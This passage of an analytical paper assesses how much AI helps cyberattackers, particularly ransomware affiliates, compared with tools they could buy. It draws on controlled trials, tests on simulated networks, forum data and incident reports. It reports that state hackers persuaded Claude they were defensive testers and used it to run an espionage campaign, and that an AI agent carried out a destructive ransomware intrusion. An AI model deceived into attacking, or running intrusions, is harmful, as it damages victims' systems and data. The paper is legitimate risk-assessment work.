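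### AI in the baseline and the choice of scenarios

Some of the attackers in SaferAI's baseline data may already have been using AI. Most of the data cover the two or three years before the study, and some come from 2025, including a survey of ransomware victims and records from LockBit's leaked database. Murray and colleagues argue that AI was too weak to matter much then, citing GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved only 5% of BountyBench's in February 2025. But GPT-4o's score doesn't fit their description of an AI that can't solve even the easiest tasks. Criminals could also have used AI for work that neither benchmark tests, such as writing phishing emails.

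A baseline that already includes some AI affects the results differently depending on how the experts reached their estimates. If they correctly judged how well attackers would do with AI, the uplift looks too small. If they instead started from the baseline and added what they thought AI would contribute, they may have counted some of its help twice and overestimated the total damage.

The separate scenarios also miss some effects of AI on the criminal market. In the initial access broker scenario, most of the harm happens when someone else uses the logins the broker sold. Murray and colleagues had to estimate that harm roughly, and suggest linking this scenario to a ransomware scenario in future. A linked model could show whether AI helps affiliates who never use it themselves, by making brokers more productive and access cheaper. If it does, buying would be worth more in the uplift formula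 in a world with AI than in one without it.

Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to provide more than negligible uplift, and Rodriguez and colleagues also favoured attacks that were likely to benefit from AI. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it means that uplift in seven of nine scenarios doesn't imply uplift in roughly 78% of all kinds of attack. If a cheap rented service already did everything that AI could do for an attacker, the expected uplift would be close to zero and the selection rule would exclude the scenario. We therefore can't use the nine scenarios to estimate how often buying makes AI unnecessary.

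## What controlled tests compare AI with

SaferAI used experts and simulated experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers. A controlled test measures the effect directly by giving AI to some people and not to others, or by letting an AI attack a test network on its own. The result still depends on what the people without AI can use instead.

### RAND's trial

RAND ran its trial of AI help for lower-skilled hackers on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government. Half of the 157 participants could use leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The models worked as chatbots, so participants had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves.

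The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Most estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI.

These results are compatible with a large effect or with none. Suppose half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two conditions, and about half of them completed the easiest chain. With 39 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 22 points, so a measured gain of 18 points could reflect a true gain of anywhere from zero to 40. The harder chains are even less informative, because when almost nobody finishes in either group, the difference in completion will be close to zero even if AI helped people get much further.

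Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the comparison would understate the time AI saved the others. A ransomware affiliate could use any time saved to make more attempts.

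Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. RAND attributes this "onboarding" uplift to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. In a real attack, an affiliate can skip much of the early work by buying a login from a broker, but he won't learn anything from it that he can use later. The trial doesn't show whether the early assistance would still help someone much if they had bought access.

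The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with a model that never refused might therefore have gained more.

RAND's summary describes the control groups only as having no AI access. To interpret the 18 points, an assessor also needs to know whether those groups could search the web, download public exploit code and use standard hacking tools. If they could, the trial measured what AI adds to these free alternatives. Otherwise, some of the 18 points may be help that a search engine would have provided.

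Some other trials have a clearer baseline. In Meta's CyberSecEval 3 (2024), 62 volunteers from the company attempted one hacking challenge with the internet but no AI, then a similar one with the internet and the model Llama 3 405B. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly. Because everyone had AI on the second challenge, the study couldn't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

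*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 people, compared participants who had AI and the internet with participants who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. AI thus gave no measurable benefit over the internet alone, but it might have helped people who had no internet access.

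### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues later gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model usage. People with chatbots had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

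This greatly increases the first term in the uplift formula, what an attacker can achieve with AI. On the hardest challenges, the chance of success rises from almost zero to near certainty, at least for someone who can use the agent as well as RAND's researchers did. The retest had no novice participants, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install.

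The only human baseline for these challenges still comes from the original control groups. RAND reports no results for people who bought access or had professional help, so the retest can't show how much uplift the agent would give them.

In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress a different model had made in the same system, which saved time and money. An agent that started with a login bought from a broker might have a similar advantage.

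### Code that somebody else wrote

Sperisen and colleagues argue that "script kiddies", attackers with little skill, previously couldn't exploit even known flaws without malicious code from more skilled programmers. Now Claude Code can write and run that code for them.

This is a fair description of what novices could do by themselves, but it is a poor baseline because novices have long used other people's code. Where a reliable public exploit exists, an agent that writes another one gives the attacker little that they couldn't already download.

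The agent adds more when a flaw is public but no exploit is, or when the public exploit fails on the victim's software version. It can also help a novice who has the right exploit but doesn't know how to use it or what to do once it works. Claude Code's ability to run exploits may therefore matter more than its ability to write them.

How to interpret the failure of RAND's control groups depends on what they were allowed to download. If they had public exploits, they must have lacked something other than code, which the agent supplied. If they had to write everything themselves, their failure exaggerates how helpless a real script kiddie would have been.

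### Testers with a full toolkit

In a trial from November 2026, described in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people to attack a test network for eight hours. Each participant used a machine running Kali, a free operating system that comes with a large collection of hacking tools. The researchers paired participants by experience, then gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

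All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, which was reachable from the internet. Of the 20 with AI, 13 went on to reach the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. AI therefore raised the share of people who reached the internal network by 50 percentage points over the baseline of free tools.

The gain came after everyone had a foothold, which is roughly what an access broker sells. This suggests AI could be a strong complement to bought access, although a foothold on an outward-facing machine isn't the same as an employee's login.

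Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person. It found 22 security weaknesses, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the internal network. On this evidence, the people and the agent complemented each other. The trial can't show whether the AI and the hacking tools also complemented each other, because nobody had to work without the tools.

A person without AI got the highest score. A criminal who could hire that person would have had less reason to use the model, so a baseline that includes hired specialists could be very different from one based on the average tester. The AI group also took 505 actions against off-limits systems, compared with eight by the group without AI. In a defended network, that much stray activity could reveal an intruder.

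Other tests vary the AI's tools instead of the person's. Anthropic describes an experiment with older models in ten test networks of 25 to 50 machines. None of the models completed a full attack alone, but they could with a purpose-built toolkit called Incalmo. *Incalmo* (2025) explains that the model only plans the attack, while specialised agents carry out the steps. The toolkit and the models clearly complemented each other. But the developers built some of the tools for these tests, so the result is weak evidence about products that criminals sell.

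A tool can also make up for a weaker model. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network. The others caught up once they had cheap additional software, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Tests without such software may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a model.

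### AISI's hardest network

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a more realistic target, the simulated network of a fictional research company called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path for models to find.

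The models started with a connection to the network and no login, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

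*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions of the test, several of which made it easier than a real attack.

| Condition | How a real attack could differ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The public version might refuse to help |
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Defenders might notice an intruder within 15 hours |
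| One of Windows' built-in protections was off | Stealing administrators' passwords could be harder |
| The software had no updates from September 2026 or later | Newer updates might close the flaws that the models used |
| There were no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | A real network might be harder or easier to attack |
| A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services | An outsider would first have to break into an outward-facing machine |

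Brokers charged an average of $439 for access to a company in early 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cost less, but it started with a connection and did the work that follows once an attacker has access, so the two prices cover different parts of an attack. An affiliate could pay for both, at a total of $607.

The $168 is also the cost per attempt in a test where every attempt succeeded. If the same model succeeded against one defended company in ten, and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost $1,680 in model usage on average. The attacker would also have to find a version of the model without safeguards and spend time choosing victims and supervising the work.

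A better comparison would be how much more brokers charge for administrator-level access than for an ordinary login to the same company. That difference is the market price of roughly the work the model did, though public figures for it are scarce.

The test compares the AI model only with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. This is strong evidence that AI has improved, but the test doesn't measure uplift for a human attacker or show how experienced criminals with bought tools would have done on the same network.

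### An experiment with four groups

To find out whether AI helps people more or less when they also have tools like those criminals can buy, researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups: AI only, tools only, both or neither. Every group would have the internet and free hacking software, since criminals can always get those.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compares four groups, but they are experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI on its own. This design can show whether AI brings a novice up to an expert's level, but not how much AI adds for someone who has bought help, because the groups don't differ in whether they bought help.

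The cyber experiment might turn out like this, using invented numbers. Suppose an attack has two stages, breaking in and working through the network. Someone with neither AI nor tools has a 20% chance of succeeding at each stage, so he completes 4% of attacks. The tools raise his chance of breaking in to 80%, so he completes 16%.

In the first scenario, AI doesn't help with breaking in but raises the chance of getting through the network to 80%. In the second, AI raises the chance of a break-in to 80%, or to 85% with the tools, but doesn't help afterwards.

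| | AI helps inside the network | AI helps with breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 4% |
| Bought-style tools | 16% | 16% |
| AI | 16% | 16% |
| Both | 64% | 17% |
| Uplift without the tools | 12 points | 12 points |
| Uplift with the tools | 48 points | 1 point |

A trial without bought-style tools would find an uplift of 12 points in both scenarios. With the two extra groups, researchers can see that AI complements the tools in the first scenario and substitutes for them in the second. If the effects of AI and the tools simply added, people with both would reach 28% (the 4% for people with neither, plus 12 points for each), so a rate above 28% indicates complements and a rate below it indicates substitutes.

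Percentage points are a better guide to harm than how many times AI multiplies success. AI makes people four times as likely to succeed whether or not they have the tools, raising the success rate from 4% to 16% without them and from 16% to 64% with them. But for every 100 attacks, it adds 12 victims without the tools and 48 with them, a difference that reporting only the fourfold increase would hide.

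The tasks need to be the right difficulty. If AI and the tools each gave people a 90% chance of success, having both could add at most 10 percentage points, and the two would look like substitutes even if they helped in different ways. Researchers would also need results for each stage to see where the help overlaps.

A trial the size of RAND's, with about 39 people in each group, would probably detect the complementarity in the first scenario but not the substitution in the second. The two uplifts differ by 36 points in the first scenario, with a margin of error of about 23 points, and by 11 points in the second, with a margin of about 21. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point difference, researchers would need about 290 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in total. If they paid each participant CNY 1,000, as Yu and colleagues did, the payments alone would total about CNY 1.2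 million.

The researchers should also count how many networks each person gets into within a fixed time, because a trial with one target per person could miss the greater speed, scale and persistence that the NCSC warns of. The NCSC has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools the attackers' agents use offer nothing new to a typical attacker.

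Part of this experiment no longer needs human participants. AISI could fix the router in Zero Energy and run the models with and without an ordinary employee's login. GPT-6.2 Astra might still succeed every time, and the useful result would then be how much time and money the login saved. GPT-5.6 Sol might be more informative, because if it succeeded only with a login, buying one would raise that model's uplift from none to a great deal.

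### Legal stand-ins for criminal services

Researchers can't send participants to buy stolen logins from criminals, so they would have to imitate what the market sells.

| Criminal service | Possible stand-in | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker | A working login to the test network | Logins that are out of date, or that the seller has sold to others |
| Rented ransomware | A harmless program that only marks files as locked | Antivirus detection, and an operator who may disappear |
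| Commercial attack software | A licensed copy | Hidden code in pirated copies |
| Hired hacker | A professional tester, paid by the hour | The difficulty of finding someone competent and honest |
| Negotiator and launderer | Role-players | Real victims' finances, and the risk of theft |

All of these stand-ins would be more reliable than the services they represent, so tests that use them would overstate how useful bought tools are. They could either overstate or understate AI uplift. If half of real purchases were worthless, uplift for buyers would be midway between the figures with and without the tools. It would fall from 48 points to 30 where AI helps inside the network, and rise from 1 point to 6.5 where AI helps with breaking in.

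Researchers can therefore run the trial with reliable tools, without cheating participants, and then adjust the results using evidence on how often real purchases fail. The adjustment would be rough, since a cheated buyer also loses time and money he could have spent on the attack.

A trial is also poor evidence of who would buy criminal tools, because its participants don't risk arrest and nobody vets them before handing over the tools. Some people who would never approach a criminal seller might still ask an AI model for help, and for them the right comparison is the trial group without bought tools.

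## Whether attackers use AI in place of bought tools

A trial can measure what AI adds for someone who has bought tools, but it can't show what criminals and spies do when they are free to choose. They may use AI instead of buying a tool, in which case AI is worth only what it saves them. They may use it to get more out of tools they have bought or downloaded. Or they may benefit from AI without ever using it themselves, because their suppliers use it.

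### What forum users get from AI

The broadest evidence comes from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (programming by describing to an AI what the program should do). They found 808,526 matching threads up to 10 December 2025. Most were older than ChatGPT, so they kept only the 97,895 started since November 2022.

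Nobody could read that many closely, so they drew samples in three ways.

| How they chose the threads | Threads |
|---|---|
| At random, spread across forums and dates | 300 |
| At random, spread across topics that a statistical model had identified | 300 |
| Everything that a language model labelled as related to AI coding or AI hacking | 2,603 |

Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model chose four-fifths of the 3,203 threads, and Hughes and colleagues warn that those threads are misleading by themselves. They make AI coding look like a common subject, but the random samples show it was a minor one.

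Beginners got little from AI. The forums had many advertisements for "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly help with crime, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or make working tools. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation and complaints that the code didn't work without an expert to fix it. The self-described developers of one such chatbot admitted it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions.

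Ordinary coding assistants saved time for people who could already program, mostly on general software work and often on lawful projects. For tools specific to cybercrime, forum users mostly stuck to ready-made scripts, which developers sell or, once they work less well, give away. A beginner who downloads one gets a script that has already worked for someone, whereas he would have to find the mistakes in a new AI-written script himself. Existing scripts were better than what these users could get from AI, so AI that writes attack code gave them almost no uplift.

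That result depends partly on the AI companies' restrictions. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The study is therefore weak evidence about what beginners would do with an equally capable model that never refused.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. Many forum users had started programming with Claude, but still mainly for general code. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Many users also reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. This is the study's best sign that AI is replacing something people used to buy, although it seems to be replacing ordinary programming. Prices would also fall if more sellers used AI to compete for the same customers.

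The forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about organised gangs, invitation-only groups or people who talk only in private. The study deliberately excludes states, and its data end too early to cover the agents released since July 2026.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, guides and AI-based tools would have appeared for sale on the forums. The absence of such products is good evidence that AI hasn't given sellers much that is new. It is weaker evidence that attackers aren't using AI in place of bought tools, because someone who can get a script from AI has no reason to buy one. For example, when forum users in the study asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed.

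### Whether access to victims limits profits

Established gangs may have little reason to replace what they buy. In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that ransomware groups already have access to more victims than they need. AI that finds more software flaws would therefore not greatly increase the number of attacks.

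Lyne and MacColl's main example is the closed group Cl0p, which used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims. The group then appeared to struggle to manage so many at once. They also point to the leaked chats of Black Basta, whose members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, debugging and checking stolen email addresses. These uses made individual tasks quicker but did not change the group's business.

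The average price of access to a company fell by more than two-thirds between early 2023 and early 2026, which suggests that gangs were not held back by a lack of access.

But Cl0p is an unusually favourable example, because it finds or obtains its own zero-days. By contrast, the ten-person affiliate in SaferAI's model breaks into only about 13 companies a year and would gladly take more victims. Of the 194 affiliates LockBit had before the police operation, 75 never reached a negotiation. Some of them may have needed an AI agent that could work through a network more than they needed cheaper access.

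The argument applies even less to activists and states, who often need access to one particular organisation.

Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter more after the break-in. Gangs steal huge amounts of data and often lack the time or the English to find the damaging parts. They cite a report that the extortion group FulcrumSec used a language model to search stolen data for material to use in negotiations. In SaferAI's model, payment was the least likely step, at 30%. If better material raised that to 45%, the affiliate would earn 50% more from the same number of break-ins. FulcrumSec's case is evidence that a group has tried this, but not that victims paid more.

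Lyne and MacColl also hold that criminals innovate when their income falls, and expect them to adopt AI agents widely only if existing methods become much less profitable. Ransomware may already be becoming less profitable. Chainalysis estimated that the share of victims who paid in 2025 may have been the lowest on record. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by an American security company, found that 59% of victims paid, down from 69% a year earlier and 78% in 2024. The two sources differ widely on how many victims pay, but both suggest that gangs have a growing reason to try new methods.

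### More flaws, and the same share exploited

More than 100,000 software flaws entered public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI finding more flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

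The number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000, even though the share has held steady at 1.4%. The number may rise further, because attackers often start using a flaw long after it becomes public.

The count doesn't show that attackers used AI. Criminals mostly use flaws that others have published, so defenders who use AI to find flaws may be giving criminals more of them to exploit. The count is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey covering 17 countries, 18% of ransomware attacks began with an exploited flaw, down from 32% a year earlier. The total number of attacks would have had to rise by 78% for the number that began this way to stay the same. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of the attacks in the survey.

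The two sets of figures are compatible, because spies and other criminals may be exploiting the additional flaws, or ransomware groups may be using more flaws but each in fewer attacks. Either explanation would fit Lyne and MacColl's view that new flaws don't automatically produce more ransomware.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered an internet-facing server through a publicly known flaw, searched it for passwords and attacked its real target, a separate database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted entire databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the mistake and corrected it in 31 seconds. Clark found no new techniques but concluded that anyone who can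 afford to run an agent can now run ransomware.

If so, the agent was a poor replacement for a rented ransomware service, which would have given the attacker a working key and a way to get paid. The agent created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is one that programming manuals use as an example. It also belongs to a real wallet, and Clark can't tell whether the attacker controls that wallet or the model repeated an address from its training data.

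The agent was much better at destroying data. Even without it, the attacker had other options, since criminals already ran large extortion campaigns against exposed databases. A fixed script could probably have deleted the data, but it could not have searched an unfamiliar server or diagnosed a failed login.

Sysdig later clarified that a human operator was involved in the attack, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*. Lyne and MacColl add that this person chose the target, built the infrastructure and supervised each stage. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports a colleague's view that a human still directed the model and looked distinctly unskilled.

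The attack deserves attention despite the operator's lack of skill. He couldn't arrange to be paid, but he still got an agent to take over and wreck a company's database. The uplift may be large compared with what he could have done alone, but there may be none compared with what he could have earned by renting ransomware.

It is also unclear whether the operator bought anything. The agent logged into the database server with the server's most powerful account, and Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. If the operator bought it, the best-known case of AI doing everything would have involved a purchased login.

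### The attacks on schools

In a later case, an attacker used AI alongside rented ransomware. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, describes how an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into the network of a group of British schools. The attacker linked the schools' separate systems so that accounts from one would work on another, and used those links to reach more schools. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker used Windows' own tools and a few public ones, including the password extractor Mimikatz.

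Bitdefender inferred the use of an AI model from the attacker's behaviour, without observing the model directly. One command used settings that didn't match the manual, as if written from memory. The timing was stronger evidence, because the next attempt after a failure came 40 to 101 seconds later whether it changed one word or rewrote everything. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model carried it out, retrying when it failed, though he can't rule out that someone was copying text between the model and the network.

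This division of work is close to what the earlier calculations would predict. The affiliate already had ransomware and could download the other tools. AI took over repetitive work inside the network, which an affiliate can't easily buy help with, so it complemented those tools. The case doesn't show how much AI helped. An experienced affiliate might have linked the systems without it, though more slowly.

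Attackers can also replace existing tools with AI-generated ones without benefiting from the change. Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* describes an intrusion involving a large collection of scripts that looked AI-generated, many of them written for that victim. The incident responders would have expected general-purpose tools. The attacker had already reached the objective by other means, so the scripts seem to have replaced free software without improving the result.

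Some forecasts go further than these cases. An NCC Group report summarised in Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) suggests that AI could make ransomware easier to scale and harder to contain. The NCSC warned in July 2026 that attackers would soon manage "fully autonomous attacks operating across the complete intrusion lifecycle" (Assured, 2026). The AISI test on the Zero Energy network makes this technically plausible, at least against a network where nobody responds to alerts. But even with an agent that can do the whole intrusion, an extortionist still has to find a launderer and persuade the victim to pay. The forecasts are more convincing for sabotage and spying, which don't depend on a ransom or on laundering money.

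### What "AI-linked" means in the 84% figure

In October 2026, news reports linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks. The figure comes from a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*).

Semperis presents the 84% figure as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", but the text of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes it as a share of surveyed victims. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had been hit more than once within a year. If 100 victims each suffered three attacks, and 84 of those victims noticed AI in just one, that would be 84% of victims but only 28% of attacks.

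The figure also combines attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems. Its summary doesn't define "AI-based" or explain how the total was calculated, but these two percentages add up to 84%. If Semperis got the total by adding them, more than half of it concerns attacks on AI systems. A criminal who takes over a company's badly protected AI assistant may not have used any AI himself.

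The 40% figure is therefore more relevant, but it still relies on what victims believe. Bitdefender's investigators studied the school attack in detail but couldn't determine which model the attacker had used, or exactly how. An IT manager is unlikely to know whether a person or a model wrote a phishing email.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports another survey, by the security company Proofpoint, in which 65% of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. They mentioned more convincing phishing, impersonation and theft of logins. This is closer to a question about uplift, but the victims could not compare the attack with the one they would have faced without AI. The criminal might instead have bought a phishing kit with a well-written template that fooled the same employee.

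Both surveys also leave out organisations that stopped the attacks on them. If AI made attacks more frequent but less likely to succeed, a survey of victims would not show it. The 84% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks in which criminals used AI, or the share that AI made possible.

### A state with an agent and public tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The hackers persuaded Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. They used it to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented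 case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

Anthropic found that the group's operation relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools" rather than custom malware, as quoted in a reader comment on Schneier (2025), *AI as Cyberattacker*. Such tools were already part of the group's baseline. Claude ran them and decided what to do with the results, work the group would otherwise have given to its staff or to a contractor like i-Soon.

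The attackers therefore used AI alongside the tools and in place of human labour. If labour were the only constraint and Claude did 80% to 90% of it, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. That is an upper limit, because people must still choose targets, check the results and make use of what they steal. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Claude's share of the work doesn't measure the uplift, because a government that can hire more hackers cheaply could have reached some of the same targets without it.

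By using Claude, the group also gave up some control. A state can keep using malware on its own servers for as long as the malware works, but an AI company can close an account. The group became as dependent on a supplier as a ransomware affiliate is, and it left its instructions with a company that could read and publish them.

Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid both problems and don't appear in such reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases prove that attackers use AI, but they include only misuse that one company noticed, so they can't show how common this use is or which tools attackers stopped buying.

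### AI on the seller's side

A buyer may also get AI's help without knowing it. Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, with encryption and ways of avoiding detection, and sold them on forums starting in January 2025. The seller appeared to depend on AI to make working malware.

CyberInsider's *Claude AI abused for writing ransomware and running extortion campaigns* lists prices of $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a program that hides Windows malware from antivirus software.

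The seller got a large uplift, since he seems to have gone from having nothing to sell to having a full range of products. His customers gained much less, because at the time they could join LockBit for $777 or get older ransomware for free. The AI-built kit may have saved a buyer the operator's 20% share of each ransom, but it came from a seller who probably couldn't repair it. The prices also don't show whether any customer collected a ransom. Sellers like this one may add as many dubious products to the market as working ones.

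AI can replace hired help as well as software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case of criminals using coding agents to extort more organisations, and CyberInsider concludes that one person with a powerful model can match the scale and efficiency of a team. A criminal who works alone because he can't find partners he trusts would benefit more from this than from another ransomware program. An experienced affiliate could use AI in place of a partner and stop sharing his income.

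There is less evidence of AI inside established ransomware services. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware or tools for sale that incorporated language models. In August 2026, ZeroFox judged in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* that criminals were probably developing agentic ransomware, but that ready-to-use kits were not yet available on dark web markets. Forum users saw more offers of resold access to Claude in 2026, but many were apparently fake, so criminals buying AI access face the same risk of fraud as those buying stolen logins.

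AI is more likely to enter these services through the analysis of stolen data. DragonForce already analyses stolen files for its affiliates, and Lyne and MacColl think that groups could sell AI analysis of the kind FulcrumSec tried. They also describe Leak Bazaar, a market that opened in March 2026 to sell data from earlier ransomware attacks. A language model that sorted such data cheaply could make old thefts profitable again, including those where the victim had paid for the data to be deleted. British police found that LockBit had kept data from victims who paid.

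If an operator adds AI to its service, every affiliate gets it at once, including those who couldn't have gotten a working script from a chatbot themselves. Most of the forum study's beginners failed because they didn't know what to ask for or how to correct the answer. A well-designed service would do both for them, much as earlier services saved criminals from having to set up their own tools.

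## How safety frameworks choose the baseline

Before releasing a new AI model, a company has to decide whether the model needs special safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, thirteen organisations had published policies for making this decision, called frontier safety frameworks, by October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that these policies have many similarities but define risk tiers and thresholds differently. The policies also differ in the baseline they compare a model with, and they leave it unclear whether that baseline includes tools that attackers buy illegally.

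A company needs a baseline to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if it has, how strong the safeguards must be. Some companies use different baselines for the two decisions.

### OpenAI's "net new" test

OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if it meets the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that attackers without frontier AI couldn't currently cause it using existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021. The test takes account of scale, attacker and cost. A harm that a government can already cause with 1,000 staff would still be net new if one person could cause it, or if anyone could cause it at a thousandth of the price.

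This wording suits bought tools, because the same attack could be net new for a teenager with no criminal contacts but not for an experienced affiliate. "Existing tools and resources" would normally include things that are illegal to buy, and criminals were already renting out ransomware in 2021.

OpenAI applies the net new test to broad categories of danger, such as cybersecurity, and only to harm that reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary ransomware attacks cause far less harm than that, so including the criminal market in the baseline would hardly affect the result.

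The market matters more for the thresholds that OpenAI applies to individual models. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

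This phrase seems to make the market relevant, since a step that attackers can buy cheaply isn't much of a bottleneck. But OpenAI then says a model can meet the threshold by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. An assessor can test for both without knowing what attackers can buy. A model that automated the discovery and exploitation of such flaws would be rated High even if every attacker could already buy exploits.

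OpenAI's "Critical" threshold involves no comparison with a baseline. A model can reach it, for example, by developing working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used this definition when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for its upcoming model Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Whether a government could buy similar exploits from a broker does not affect such a decision. This kind of threshold does not change when the market changes, but a model can cross it without giving some attackers anything new.

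In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three cyber tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to publicly available resources, or material technical help with active operations that use known methods |
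| 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by removing existing bottlenecks, with the same two examples as for High |
| 3 | Meet the definition of Critical |

Tier 1, the lowest tier, is very broad. It covers a model that merely repeats a public tutorial. It also covers a model that guides a ransomware affiliate through an unfamiliar network using known methods, which could give him a large uplift, as long as the model doesn't automate the attack or remove some other bottleneck.

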